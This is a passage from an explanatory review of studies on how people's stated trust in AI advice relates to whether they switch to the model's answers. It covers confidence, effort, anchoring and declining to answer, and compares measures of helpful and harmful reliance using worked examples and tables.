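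Kopka and colleagues' trust questionnaire was very consistent, with a reliability of 0.94. Under the assumptions above, their observed correlation of 0.35 would correspond to a true one of about 0.72. That figure is only a rough estimate, because people rated the same piece of advice they had just accepted or rejected. Some of what the formula treats as chance may be a reaction to that advice, which would also affect their ratings. The calculation still shows that 0.35 is a high correlation for a single yes-or-no decision.

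Measurement noise cannot fully explain the weak correlation. If the two measures in the studies in Patton's review had reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, correcting for noise would raise the average correlation only from 0.15 to 0.24.

### Comparing people, and following one person over time

All the correlations so far compare different people. They answer the question of whether someone with a higher trust rating follows a model more than someone with a lower one. Whether the same person follows it more when their trust goes up is a separate question, and it can have a different answer. Suppose Carla and David use a model for two weeks:

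| | Trust in week 1 | Switch fraction in week 1 | Trust in week 2 | Switch fraction in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 3 | 60% | 5 | 80% |
| David | 6 | 40% | 8 | 60% |

Carla and David both switch to the model's answer more often in the week when they trust it more. But in each week, David reports more trust than Carla and switches less often. He may know more about the subject than she does, or he may tend to give high ratings. A researcher who saw only one week would find a negative relationship between trust and switching.

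To study changes over time, researchers have to ask about trust repeatedly. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had sixty graduates answer science questions and twenty doctors diagnose patients from descriptions of symptoms. Each person worked through thirty problems in a two-step design with a simulated AI system. After every problem they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers checked whether each rating predicted switching to the AI's answer on the next problem. Participants gave the rating before making that decision, so they could not have based the rating on it.

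The correlations between trust and switching were high, from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three versions of the task. However, Srinivasan and Thomason calculated them from averages rather than individual decisions. They grouped all the disagreements by the trust rating that preceded them, then correlated the ratings with the fraction of disagreements at each rating in which people switched.

Averaging removes most of the differences between individual decisions. Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 25% at a trust rating of 0 to 75% at a rating of 10, and people use every rating equally often. With enough data, the average switching rates for the eleven ratings would lie on a straight line, so their correlation with the ratings would be 1. The correlation between the ratings and single decisions would be only 0.32, because at every rating some people switch and others don't. The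 figures of 0.80 to 0.95 therefore can't be compared with the 0.58 from the countries task.

The groups also differ in whose decisions they contain. People who generally distrust the AI make many of the decisions at low ratings, and people who generally trust it make many of those at high ratings. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this problem in their later analyses. Their correlations show that switching is more common after high ratings, but not how much of this comes from changes in each person's trust and how much from differences between people. Separating the two would require comparing each person's ratings with that person's own average.

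Doctors still behaved very differently at different levels of trust. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate from records of the interactions when a person's trust was low or high. Neither simple rules nor trained models could do this accurately. A trust rating can help predict what people will do on average even when the rating can't be estimated accurately from their behaviour.

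### When ratings and behaviour diverge

Some studies report that people's behaviour did not match their stated trust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 invented patient cases with an AI recommendation. For each case, they accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was right. They rated their trust in wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than in right ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748).

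This is worrying for patients, but it is weaker evidence of a gap between trust and behaviour than it may seem. Acceptance fell along with trust, from 84% of the right recommendations to 50% of the wrong ones. A typical trust rating for wrong recommendations was estimated at about 4, the midpoint of the scale, which is consistent with accepting half of them. The study did not directly test whether a clinician was more likely to accept the particular recommendations that he or she trusted more.

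Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, compared ratings and behaviour one decision at a time. They asked 112 people to predict, with a model's help, whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. After each final prediction, participants rated how much they had relied on the model and how much they trusted its prediction. When they had switched to the model's answer, their reliance ratings were 33% higher than on other trials, but trust ratings were only 5.5% higher. Papantonis and Belle take this as a sign that switching reflects reliance rather than trust, though they had too few switches to test the difference properly.

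The comparison probably understates the link between switching and trust, because the "other trials" include every trial where the model's prediction matched the participant's first answer. People have good reason to trust a prediction they have just made themselves, so trust ratings on those trials should be high. A fairer comparison would use only trials where the model disagreed with the participant's first answer, and compare trust when participants switched with trust when they kept their own answer.

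Participants' reliance ratings in Papantonis and Belle's study also suggest that some of their agreement with the model was coincidental. Participants rated their reliance on the model below 3 out of 7 on 29% of the trials where they agreed with it. When they were confident in their own answer, they gave higher trust ratings but lower reliance ratings, which suggests that the two ratings measure different things.

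Colombatto and colleagues asked participants, before or after the countries task, to rate how likely ChatGPT was to have conscious experiences. Those who gave higher ratings also reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not switch to its answers more often. The correlation with switching was −0.10, with strong evidence against a positive relationship. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence did take its advice more often. A general trust rating may therefore include some warmth towards a system as well as an expectation that its answers will be right, and only the expectation gives people a reason to switch.

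### What a low correlation means

When the correlation is low, we can't safely infer one person's trust from their behaviour. Even at 0.58, the highest figure for individuals in the table, nearly a third of people with above-average trust would switch less often than average. At Patton's 0.15, using switching to guess whether someone's trust is above average would be little better than tossing a coin. A company that labels employees as distrustful because they seldom take a model's advice would often be wrong.

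Trust can have a large effect on behaviour even when the correlation between them is low. Suppose each extra point of trust makes anyone switch to the model's answer in 5 percentage points more of their disagreements. If trust ratings in a sample have a standard deviation of one point, differences in trust produce a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in switching. If everything else that affects switching, such as knowledge of the subject, independently produces a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the correlation is 5 / √(5² + 30²), or about 0.16. Yet raising everyone's trust by four points would raise switching by 20 percentage points. The correlation is low only because people in this sample have similar levels of trust and differ a great deal in other ways that affect switching.

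A high correlation between stated trust and following a model does not show that trust makes people follow it. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants saw after every problem whether the AI had been right. A run of correct answers could have raised their trust ratings and, separately, given them a good reason to follow the next piece of advice. People may also report trust because they have already followed a model, since most questionnaires are given after people have used it.

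Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids some of these problems. In the speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues, average trust ratings varied across conditions in much the same way as agreement and switching. The switch fraction can therefore show that one group expects more of a model than another, even if it ranks individuals by trust poorly. It is less reliable for measuring how much more, because Patton and Wickens found that when a machine improved, ratings changed about twice as fast as behaviour.

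## What besides trust makes people switch or stay?

Even the trust rating that best predicted switching left about two-thirds of the differences between people unexplained. Some of the rest is chance, but people also have reasons other than trust for taking a model's answer or keeping their own. They may doubt their first answer, want to avoid the work of checking, have no way to say they don't know, or feel committed to what they said first.

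### Confidence in one's own answer

When a person and a model disagree, the person has to judge which of them is more likely to be right. Suppose Emma and Frank both expect a model to be right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, and both disagree with it on the same question. Emma is 60% sure of her answer and Frank is 90% sure of his. If c is a person's confidence, and their mistakes are independent of the model's, then:

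Chance that the model is right = 0.75(1 − c) / [0.75(1 − c) + 0.25c]

This gives 67% for Emma and 25% for Frank. Emma therefore has good reason to switch and Frank to stay, although they trust the model equally. By this reasoning, people should switch whenever they think the model is more likely to be right than they are.

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray reported that operators tend to use automation more often when they trust it highly and have little confidence in themselves. Patton tested the idea in three experiments in which people chose whether to turn on an automated aid. That choice is closer to the trust fall game that Miller recommends than to switching answers.

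In the first experiment, about 150 students matched package barcodes while also dispatching trucks as they filled up. An optional alert told them when a truck was full, and was right for 13 of 15 trucks. After practising with and without the alert, students chose twice whether to turn it on. Those who never used it trusted it less than the others did, but those who used it once trusted it about as much as those who used it twice. Self-confidence differed across all three groups, and the most confident students used the alert least. Patton asked students to rate their trust and self-confidence after each choice, so the choices may have influenced the ratings.

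The third experiment gives a clearer picture. Participants watched ships move around a screen and tried to spot a hostile one, with an optional aid that highlighted suspects. One group of 41 people chose whether to use the aid with two ships on the screen, and again with fifteen:

| | 2 ships | 15 ships |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the aid | 3.20 | 3.21 |
| Average self-confidence | 3.31 | 2.43 |
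| Trials with the aid turned on | 45% | about 70% |

Trust stayed the same while use of the aid rose by about 25 percentage points. A researcher who measured trust by use would have concluded that trust had risen sharply. The fall in self-confidence may not fully explain the rise in use, because the number of ships still predicted use after Patton controlled for self-confidence. Across all conditions, use of the aid correlated at −0.28 with self-confidence, 0.12 with trust, and 0.32 with the difference between the two. Even the difference accounts for only about 10% of the variation in use.

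People's opinion of their own skill seems to matter more than their actual skill. The second experiment used the same ship task. The aid raised accuracy from 26% to 43%, but people who did badly without it were no more likely to turn it on than people who did well (the correlation was 0.007). In the truck experiment, a harder version of the task lowered students' scores but not their self-confidence, and they used the alert about as often as before.

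These results may not apply when people see advice whether they want it or not. Patton notes that in a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, where the aid was always on, trust affected how much people relied on the aid, but self-confidence did not.

Kornowicz and Thommes (2025), in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, did find a link between self-confidence and switching when the advice was not optional. They asked 216 people in the UK to use medical data to judge whether patients had heart disease, and match statistics to judge whether the home team had won a football match. Participants gave an answer, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and saw the model's prediction if it differed. They switched on 45% of the 2,669 disagreements. For every 20 points of extra confidence, the chance of switching fell by about 10 percentage points.

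Kornowicz and Thommes did not vary people's confidence, so something else could explain part of the link. For example, people may have been more confident on easier questions and also had better reasons to keep their answers to them.

The subject of the question also affected switching. Participants switched on 54% of disagreements about heart disease and 38% of those about football, and the gap was 18 points after the researchers adjusted for confidence. Yet the model was right in only 53% of the heart disease disagreements, compared with 69% of the football ones, so participants switched more on the task where switching helped them less. They had no information about the model's accuracy on either task. They may have expected a computer to be better at medicine than at football, which would be a difference in trust, but the experiment did not test this.

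### Effort, reward and time

Checking a model's answer takes far more work than copying it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer without examining it. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does one part of the task while the person stays in charge of the reasoning.

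Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

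Participants could consult a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the others, with a short argument either way. The first experiment compared 238 people who had the chatbot with 121 who did not:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
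| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

A chatbot that was right raised accuracy by 25 points, and one that was wrong lowered it by 14 (15 in the paper's abstract). These averages cover all questions, but participants opened the chatbot only slightly more than half the time. If it had no effect when unopened, its effect when opened must have been nearly twice as large, a gain of about 46 points or a loss of about 27.

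When participants opened the chatbot, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. The 80% comes from the first experiment alone. The paper also reports 73% for wrong answers across all three experiments, which included people who worked under a time limit and people who received rewards and feedback. The rewarded group followed wrong answers only 58% of the time, which lowers the average. The 80% and 73% figures both exclude questions on which people did not open the chatbot. In the first experiment, people opened the chatbot and gave its wrong answer on about 42% of all the questions it was set to get wrong.

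Some people probably matched the chatbot's wrong answers by coincidence, because people without a chatbot got 54% of the questions wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same obvious answer. The percentages also don't show how hard people thought, since someone who checks the chatbot's argument and is fooled counts the same as someone who copies the answer without reading the argument.

The third experiment tested whether people would follow fewer wrong answers if they had more reason to think. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people who got neither rewards nor feedback.

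The feedback could also have taught people that the chatbot was unreliable, and they may have rejected more answers because they trusted it less. Two other results suggest that effort was at least part of the reason. The rewarded group followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often than the others did (92% against 88%), although a loss of trust alone should have made them follow those answers less often. They also did much better on a question that everyone answered without the chatbot (64% against 42% correct), where trust in it could not matter. But the same people received both the rewards and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

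In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each question. Shaw and Nave expected hurried people to rely on the chatbot more, but the results did not clearly support this:

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 54% | 50% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 75% | 72% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80% | 67% |

A time limit leaves people less time both to work out an answer themselves and to ask a chatbot and type in its answer. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may help to explain the drop in the bottom row. But when they pooled the three experiments, they found more surrender under time pressure (p = 0.044). That analysis compares people who followed wrong advice with people who rejected it and found the right answer, which participants under time pressure did only 6% of the time. The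 time limit seems mainly to have made it harder for people to replace wrong advice with the right answer.

### Being able to say "I don't know"

Most of the experiments described so far made people choose an answer to every question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that the study's language model nearly always got wrong, so that good answers could not be the reason anyone followed it.

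The table shows how often people declined to answer, for example by writing "I don't know" or leaving a blank. In the groups with stakes, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, with stakes | AI, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: stored AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
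| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of any stakes at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The largest fall was in experiment 1b, from 44% to 3%, but the pattern was the same in every experiment. It didn't matter whether people had to ask for the advice or were shown it automatically.

Without stakes, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI only 9.2%, although those with AI attempted more. Some people must therefore have given up right answers, or stopped looking for them, in favour of the AI's wrong advice. In experiment 2, average confidence without stakes was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it.

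Under Marcoccia and colleagues' stakes, answering a question earns money on average only if the person is more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 3, people with stakes and no AI were right on 27% of questions and wrong on 32%, and lost an average of half a cent per question. Those with AI were right on 16% and wrong on 76%. They lost an average of six cents per question and would have done much better by declining every one.

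The stakes still had some effect in experiment 3, where they reduced how often people asked for advice, from 5.3 to 4.5 of the six questions, and raised the accuracy of people with AI from 11% to 16%. Small rewards can therefore make people more careful with an AI, although Yin and colleagues detected no effect of a bonus on agreement or switching.

When an experiment forces people to choose an answer, researchers can't tell whether the model's advice replaced an opinion or supplied an answer where there was no opinion. Suppose Grace answers 100 yes-or-no questions but has an opinion on only 60 of them. She guesses on the other 40, disagrees with the model on 20 of those by chance, and switches every time because she has no opinion to keep. On the 60 questions where she has an opinion, she disagrees with the model 15 times and always keeps her answer. She switches in 20 of 35 disagreements,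 so her switch fraction is 57%, yet she never abandoned an answer she believed. If she had been able to say "I don't know", the researcher would have recorded 15 disagreements, no switches, and 40 questions where she had no answer and took the model's.

A person who sees the model disagree may lose confidence in their own answer without gaining any in the model's, and may prefer not to answer. If the study forces a final answer to a yes-or-no question, the researcher has to count that person as having either stayed or switched, which hides their preference not to answer.

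Marcoccia and colleagues suggest several reasons why people stopped declining to answer. They may have trusted the AI, they may have found it easier to answer once an answer was in front of them, or the AI's fluent wording may have made them less doubtful. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and the result can be read as a measure of trust only if the first is correct. The experiments also do not show whether people would decline as rarely if the AI were usually right.

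### Answering before or after seeing the advice

In a two-step experiment, people may be reluctant to abandon an initial answer they have worked on, and reconsidering it takes effort. In a one-step experiment, they may instead be biased towards the model's advice, which can act as an anchor, a starting point that people don't move far enough away from. A person might therefore follow the model more in a one-step experiment than in a two-step one, even if they trust it equally in both.

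*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI system estimated how likely each finding was, and a red triangle marked those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after giving provisional answers.

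Final answers matched the AI on 91% of findings in the one-step group and 89% in the two-step group. Agreement was bound to be high in both groups because most findings were absent and the AI marked only 11% of all findings as present. When the AI marked a finding as present, radiologists did too 71% of the time in the one-step group and 65% in the two-step group. With so few participants, neither difference is strong evidence (one-sided p = 0.04 and 0.07).

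The radiologists in the two-step group revised only 70 of 10,560 answers. They switched to the AI's answer on about 5% of initial disagreements, compared with 45% in the experiment by Kornowicz and Thommes. That 5% implies that they agreed with the AI on about 88.4% of findings before they saw its output. If the one-step group would have agreed equally often without the advice, seeing it reduced their disagreement from 11.6% to 9.0% of findings, or by a little over a fifth. On this estimate, radiologists who saw the advice first were about four times as likely to adopt an answer they would otherwise have disagreed with. The estimate is very rough, because each group's agreement rate has a standard error of one percentage point.

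The red triangles provide a better test. The AI's estimates of 58% and 62% are almost the same, but only a finding with the higher estimate got a triangle. Fogliato and colleagues compared how often radiologists recorded findings just below and just above the cut-off:

| | Just below 60% | Just above 60% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 20% | 48% | 28 points |
| Two steps | 25% | 40% | 15 points |

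The triangle can't explain most of the 15-point difference in the two-step group, because those radiologists had settled nearly all their answers before they saw it. The findings just above the cut-off were probably easier to see on the X-rays. The additional 13 points in the one-step group are therefore a better estimate of the triangle's influence when radiologists saw it from the start.

This influence appeared mostly in non-urgent findings. When the AI marked one of these, radiologists recorded it 76% of the time in one step and 65% in two. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that anchoring matters less when people look hard for themselves. They also mention an earlier experiment on a different task that detected no anchoring effect.

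Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, varied when people saw a model's advice, to make them think. They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some versions, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In others, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The researchers call these three requirements "cognitive forcing functions".

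When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once, and 48% of the time if they first had to answer, wait or click. The 48% is an average over all three obstacles, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them, so a delay or an extra click may work as well as answering first. The results therefore support effort as an explanation at least as much as commitment.

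Average trust ratings were 3.91 out of 5 when the suggestion appeared at once and 3.72 with an obstacle. The difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09), although trust may have fallen slightly. Changing the screen made people follow wrong advice 16 points less often without clearly changing their reported trust.

Researchers using the two-step design need people's initial answers to tell the model's influence from coincidental agreement, but these experiments show that asking for an initial answer can reduce that influence. A switch fraction from a two-step experiment may therefore underestimate how often people would adopt the same model's answers in software that shows those answers immediately.

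### When a change in switching shows a change in trust

An experimenter can rule out many of these causes by giving every group the same questions, rewards, time, answer options and order of events, and by assigning people to groups at random. Any initial differences in self-confidence between groups are then due only to chance. But the experimental treatment can still change other things besides trust.

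In the speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, a feedback screen showed subjects both their own score and the model's. Subjects may have switched to the model's answer more often afterwards because they expected more of the model or because they expected less of themselves. Showing some subjects only the model's score and others only their own would help to separate these explanations.

Comparisons between separate studies are harder to interpret because their conditions usually differ. If people switch more in a 2026 experiment than in one from 2019, they may trust AI more, or they may have been given harder questions or paid nothing for right answers. The same problem arises when a company compares switching before and after it redesigns a product. If Kornowicz and Thommes's estimate applied to the company's users, and the redesign left them 10 points less confident in their first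 answers, switching would rise by about 5 percentage points even if their trust did not change.

The simplest safeguard is to ask people how confident they are in each initial answer before they see the advice. If switching rises while confidence and the other conditions stay the same, higher trust becomes a much more likely explanation. Every group has to be asked, because the question itself may change behaviour. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that their confidence question encouraged people to guess. When they asked it, only 17% of responses without AI or stakes were "I don't know", compared with 32% in the next experiment, when they left it out.

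## How can helpful reliance be told from harmful reliance?

A switch fraction measures how often people gave up their own answers, but not whether those answers were wrong. Suppose Hugo and Iris each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, get 65 right at first, and disagree with a model on 41. Each switches to the model's answer 13 times, so both have a switch fraction of 32% and an agreement fraction of 72%. But Hugo gives up only wrong answers and finishes with 78 right, while Iris gives up only right answers and finishes with 52.

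To tell helpful reliance from harmful reliance, a researcher has to know the right answers. The person's initial answer, the model's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations.

We can fill them in for Ana, from the earlier example. She was right on 65 of her 100 questions at first, and the model was right on 80. They disagreed on 41, of which the model got 28 right and Ana got 13 right. Suppose that 20 of her 26 switches were to right advice and 6 were to wrong advice. (This makes her a little more selective than we assumed when calculating her kappa.) She then keeps 7 of the 13 right answers she had where the model was wrong. She and the model were also both right on 52 questions, so she finishes with 52 + 20 + 7 = 79 right answers. That is 14 more than she had on her own, but one fewer than if she had copied the model every time.

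Raees and Papangelis describe three ways researchers label the eight cases. The traditional view, as they call it, counts every task, whether the advice was right or wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count only tasks on which the person and the model initially disagreed. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, ask whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

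| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Ana's tasks | Counting every task | Counting disagreements | Judging influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
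| Wrong | Right | Right | 20 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 52 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

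The term "beneficial over-reliance" in the last column can confuse readers because it sounds like a contradiction. In that column, "over-reliance" means any switch to the AI's answer, including from a wrong answer to a right one. Most other researchers use the word only for following advice that the person should have rejected.

All three approaches evaluate reliance by its outcome, so following wrong advice counts as a mistake even if the person had good reason to follow it.

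### Counting every task

Researchers who count every task define over-reliance as how often a person's final answer matches the model's advice when that advice is wrong. Ana received wrong advice on 20 tasks and gave the model's wrong answer on 13, so her over-reliance is 65%. Under-reliance is how often the final answer differs from the model's advice when that advice is right. Ana received right advice on 80 tasks and gave a different answer on 8, so her under-reliance is 10%.

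Researchers can calculate both rates in a one-step design, because they need only the advice, the final answer and the correct answer. But both rates include answers that agree or disagree with the advice by coincidence. If Ana had ignored the model, she would still have matched its wrong answer on 7 of 20 tasks and missed its right answer on 28 of 80. Both rates would be 35%, which is her own error rate. Training that improved her unaided answers would lower both rates, even if she still ignored the advice.

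One could argue for including the seven tasks that Ana and the model both got wrong. A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis and then accepts a model's confirmation has missed two errors, their own and the model's, and might have looked again if the model had not agreed. Schemmer and colleagues reply that it makes an ethical difference whether an AI led someone into a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

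### Counting only disagreements

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four cases in which the initial answer matches the advice. The switch fraction also excludes such cases. If the final answer differs from both the initial answer and the advice, they attribute the change to collaboration rather than reliance.

They then calculate two rates:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / tasks with a wrong initial answer and right advice

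Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept / tasks with a right initial answer and wrong advice

Ana's RAIR is 20 / 28, or 71%, and her RSR is 7 / 13, or 54%. Under this approach, her over-reliance is 6 / 13, or 46%, and her under-reliance is 8 / 28, or 29%. One paper could therefore report Ana's over-reliance as 65% and another as 46%, and both would be correct.

RAIR and RSR mean little on their own. A person who always switches has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and a person who never switches has the reverse. If someone switches equally often to right and wrong advice, the two rates add up to 100%. Ana's add up to 125% because she switches to right advice 71% of the time and to wrong advice 46% of the time. This gap of 25 percentage points measures how well she tells good advice from bad.

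This check changes the reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, in a two-step design with a small payment for each right answer. Half of the people also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most affected the model's prediction. The analysis covers 199 people:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
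|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Switched to wrong advice (1 − RSR) | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| Change in accuracy after advice | −1.6 points | +2.5 points |

In the group without explanations, people switched to right advice almost as rarely as to wrong advice. Their high RSR therefore seems to reflect a general reluctance to switch, although Schemmer and colleagues take it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The gap between the two rates of switching was 1.5 percentage points without explanations and 8.4 with them. The rise in RAIR was of borderline significance (p = 0.05), but the two groups' changes in accuracy also differed (p = 0.02), which suggests that the explanations helped a little.

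Explanations did not affect how much people said they trusted the model. People who reported more trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, the same pattern that Küper and colleagues found among dermatologists.

Researchers should report both rates because RAIR alone can make an explanation look successful even when it lowers RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation.

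A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised such a score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. If right advice is more common than wrong advice, a combined score rises when people follow more advice, whether right or wrong.

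### From the two rates to accuracy

On yes-or-no questions, RAIR and RSR determine the switch fraction once we know how often the model is right when it disagrees with the person. If p is that share, then:

Switch fraction = p × RAIR + (1 − p) × (1 − RSR)

Accuracy on initial disagreements = p × RAIR + (1 − p) × RSR

Accuracy on initial disagreements is the share of those tasks on which the final answer is right. For Ana, p is 28 / 41, or 68%. The first formula gives her switch fraction, 63%, and the second gives her accuracy, 27 / 41, or 66%. She would have scored 68% on these tasks by always switching and 32% by never switching.

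The formulas differ only in the last term. Switching to wrong advice raises the switch fraction but lowers accuracy, which is how Hugo and Iris could have the same switch fraction but final accuracies 26 points apart.

Schemmer and colleagues set a demanding standard for appropriate reliance. They say that people achieve it only if they do better with the model than either they or the model would do alone. To beat the model, a person has to keep more right answers against wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice. If nobody changes an answer that already matches the advice, the condition is:

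RSR × (tasks where only the person was right at first) > (1 − RAIR) × (tasks where only the model was right)

For Ana, the left side is 7 and the right side is 8, so she falls one answer short of the model. She has not relied on the model appropriately by this standard, even though it raised her score from 65 to 79. The participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment did not meet the standard either.

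### Asking whether the influence helped

The approach of Cabitza and colleagues puts less weight on beating the model and more on what changed because of it. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, a later paper that Cabitza co-wrote, give formulas for measuring the change. One of them compares the odds of a right answer with and without advice:

AI decision impact = (right / wrong answers after advice) / (right / wrong answers before advice)

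For Ana this is (79 / 21) / (65 / 35), or about 2.0, so the model doubled her odds of being right. For Hugo it is 1.9 and for Iris 0.6. A value below 1 means people did worse after seeing the advice.

Two other formulas measure two sources of harm separately. "Automation bias" compares the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it. "Self-anchoring bias" compares the odds of rejecting right advice after a wrong initial answer with the odds of accepting it. A value well above 1 on either measure means the harmful response is more common. Ana scores 0.85 for automation bias, (6 / 94) / (7 / 93), and 0.35 for self-anchoring bias, (8 / 92) / (20 / 80).

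Campagner and colleagues applied these measures to four medical studies with a two-step design. Two of the studies show that agreement is a poor measure of benefit. In one, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries in 120 MRI scans. In the other, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays.

| | MRI scans | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 71% | 72% |
| Switches to the AI's answer, as a share of all decisions | 3% | 19% |
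| AI decision impact | 1.06 | 2.00 |
| Automation bias | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 6.94 | 0.20 |

Radiologists and orthopaedists agreed with the AI almost equally often, but it barely changed the radiologists' odds of being right and doubled the orthopaedists' odds. When radiologists were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its advice roughly seven times as often as they accepted it. The X-ray figures come from only 84 decisions, so they are much less certain.

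The MRI study also shows that people sometimes move away from advice they had agreed with. Radiologists changed 6% of their answers but changed only 3% to the AI's answer, so about half of the changes were departures from agreement. RAIR and RSR don't count these departures.

Campagner and colleagues object that RAIR and RSR are imprecise because they use only part of the data. They argue that their own two bias measures are more precise because the formulas use all the tasks. But tasks on which Ana and the model agreed add no information about how she responds to wrong advice. Her automation bias still depends on 6 harmful switches and 7 kept answers, and its 95% range runs from about 0.3 to 2.7. That range includes both a strong tendency to resist wrong advice and a strong tendency to accept it.

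A better objection is that RAIR and RSR don't measure the benefit of a model confirming a right answer. They leave out 59 of Ana's 100 tasks, although a model that agreed with her might have given her the confidence to act. Campagner and colleagues try to include this effect by asking how confident people are before and after the advice. A task on which the person and the AI are both right throughout counts as appropriate reliance only if the person's confidence rises, and one on which both are wrong throughout counts only if it falls. If Ana's confidence rose on 30 of her 52 shared right answers and fell on 2 of her 7 shared wrong ones, her score would be (20 + 7 + 30 + 2) / 100 = 59%.

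Experts may score low on this measure because someone who is already certain cannot become more confident. The radiologists in the MRI study scored only 28%, although 79% of their initial answers were right.

### All the measures in one experiment

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) reported agreement, switching, accuracy, RAIR and RSR side by side. They asked 249 people to read short arguments and answer a multiple-choice question with four options about each. People answered, saw an AI's advice, and answered again, earning ten pence for each right final answer. The questions came in two batches of six, and the advice was right on four in each batch.

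After each batch, people estimated how many of their final answers were right. He and colleagues divided them into those who had underestimated their score on the first batch, those who had estimated it correctly, and those who had overestimated it:

| First batch | Underestimated | Estimated correctly | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 53% | 32% |
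| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
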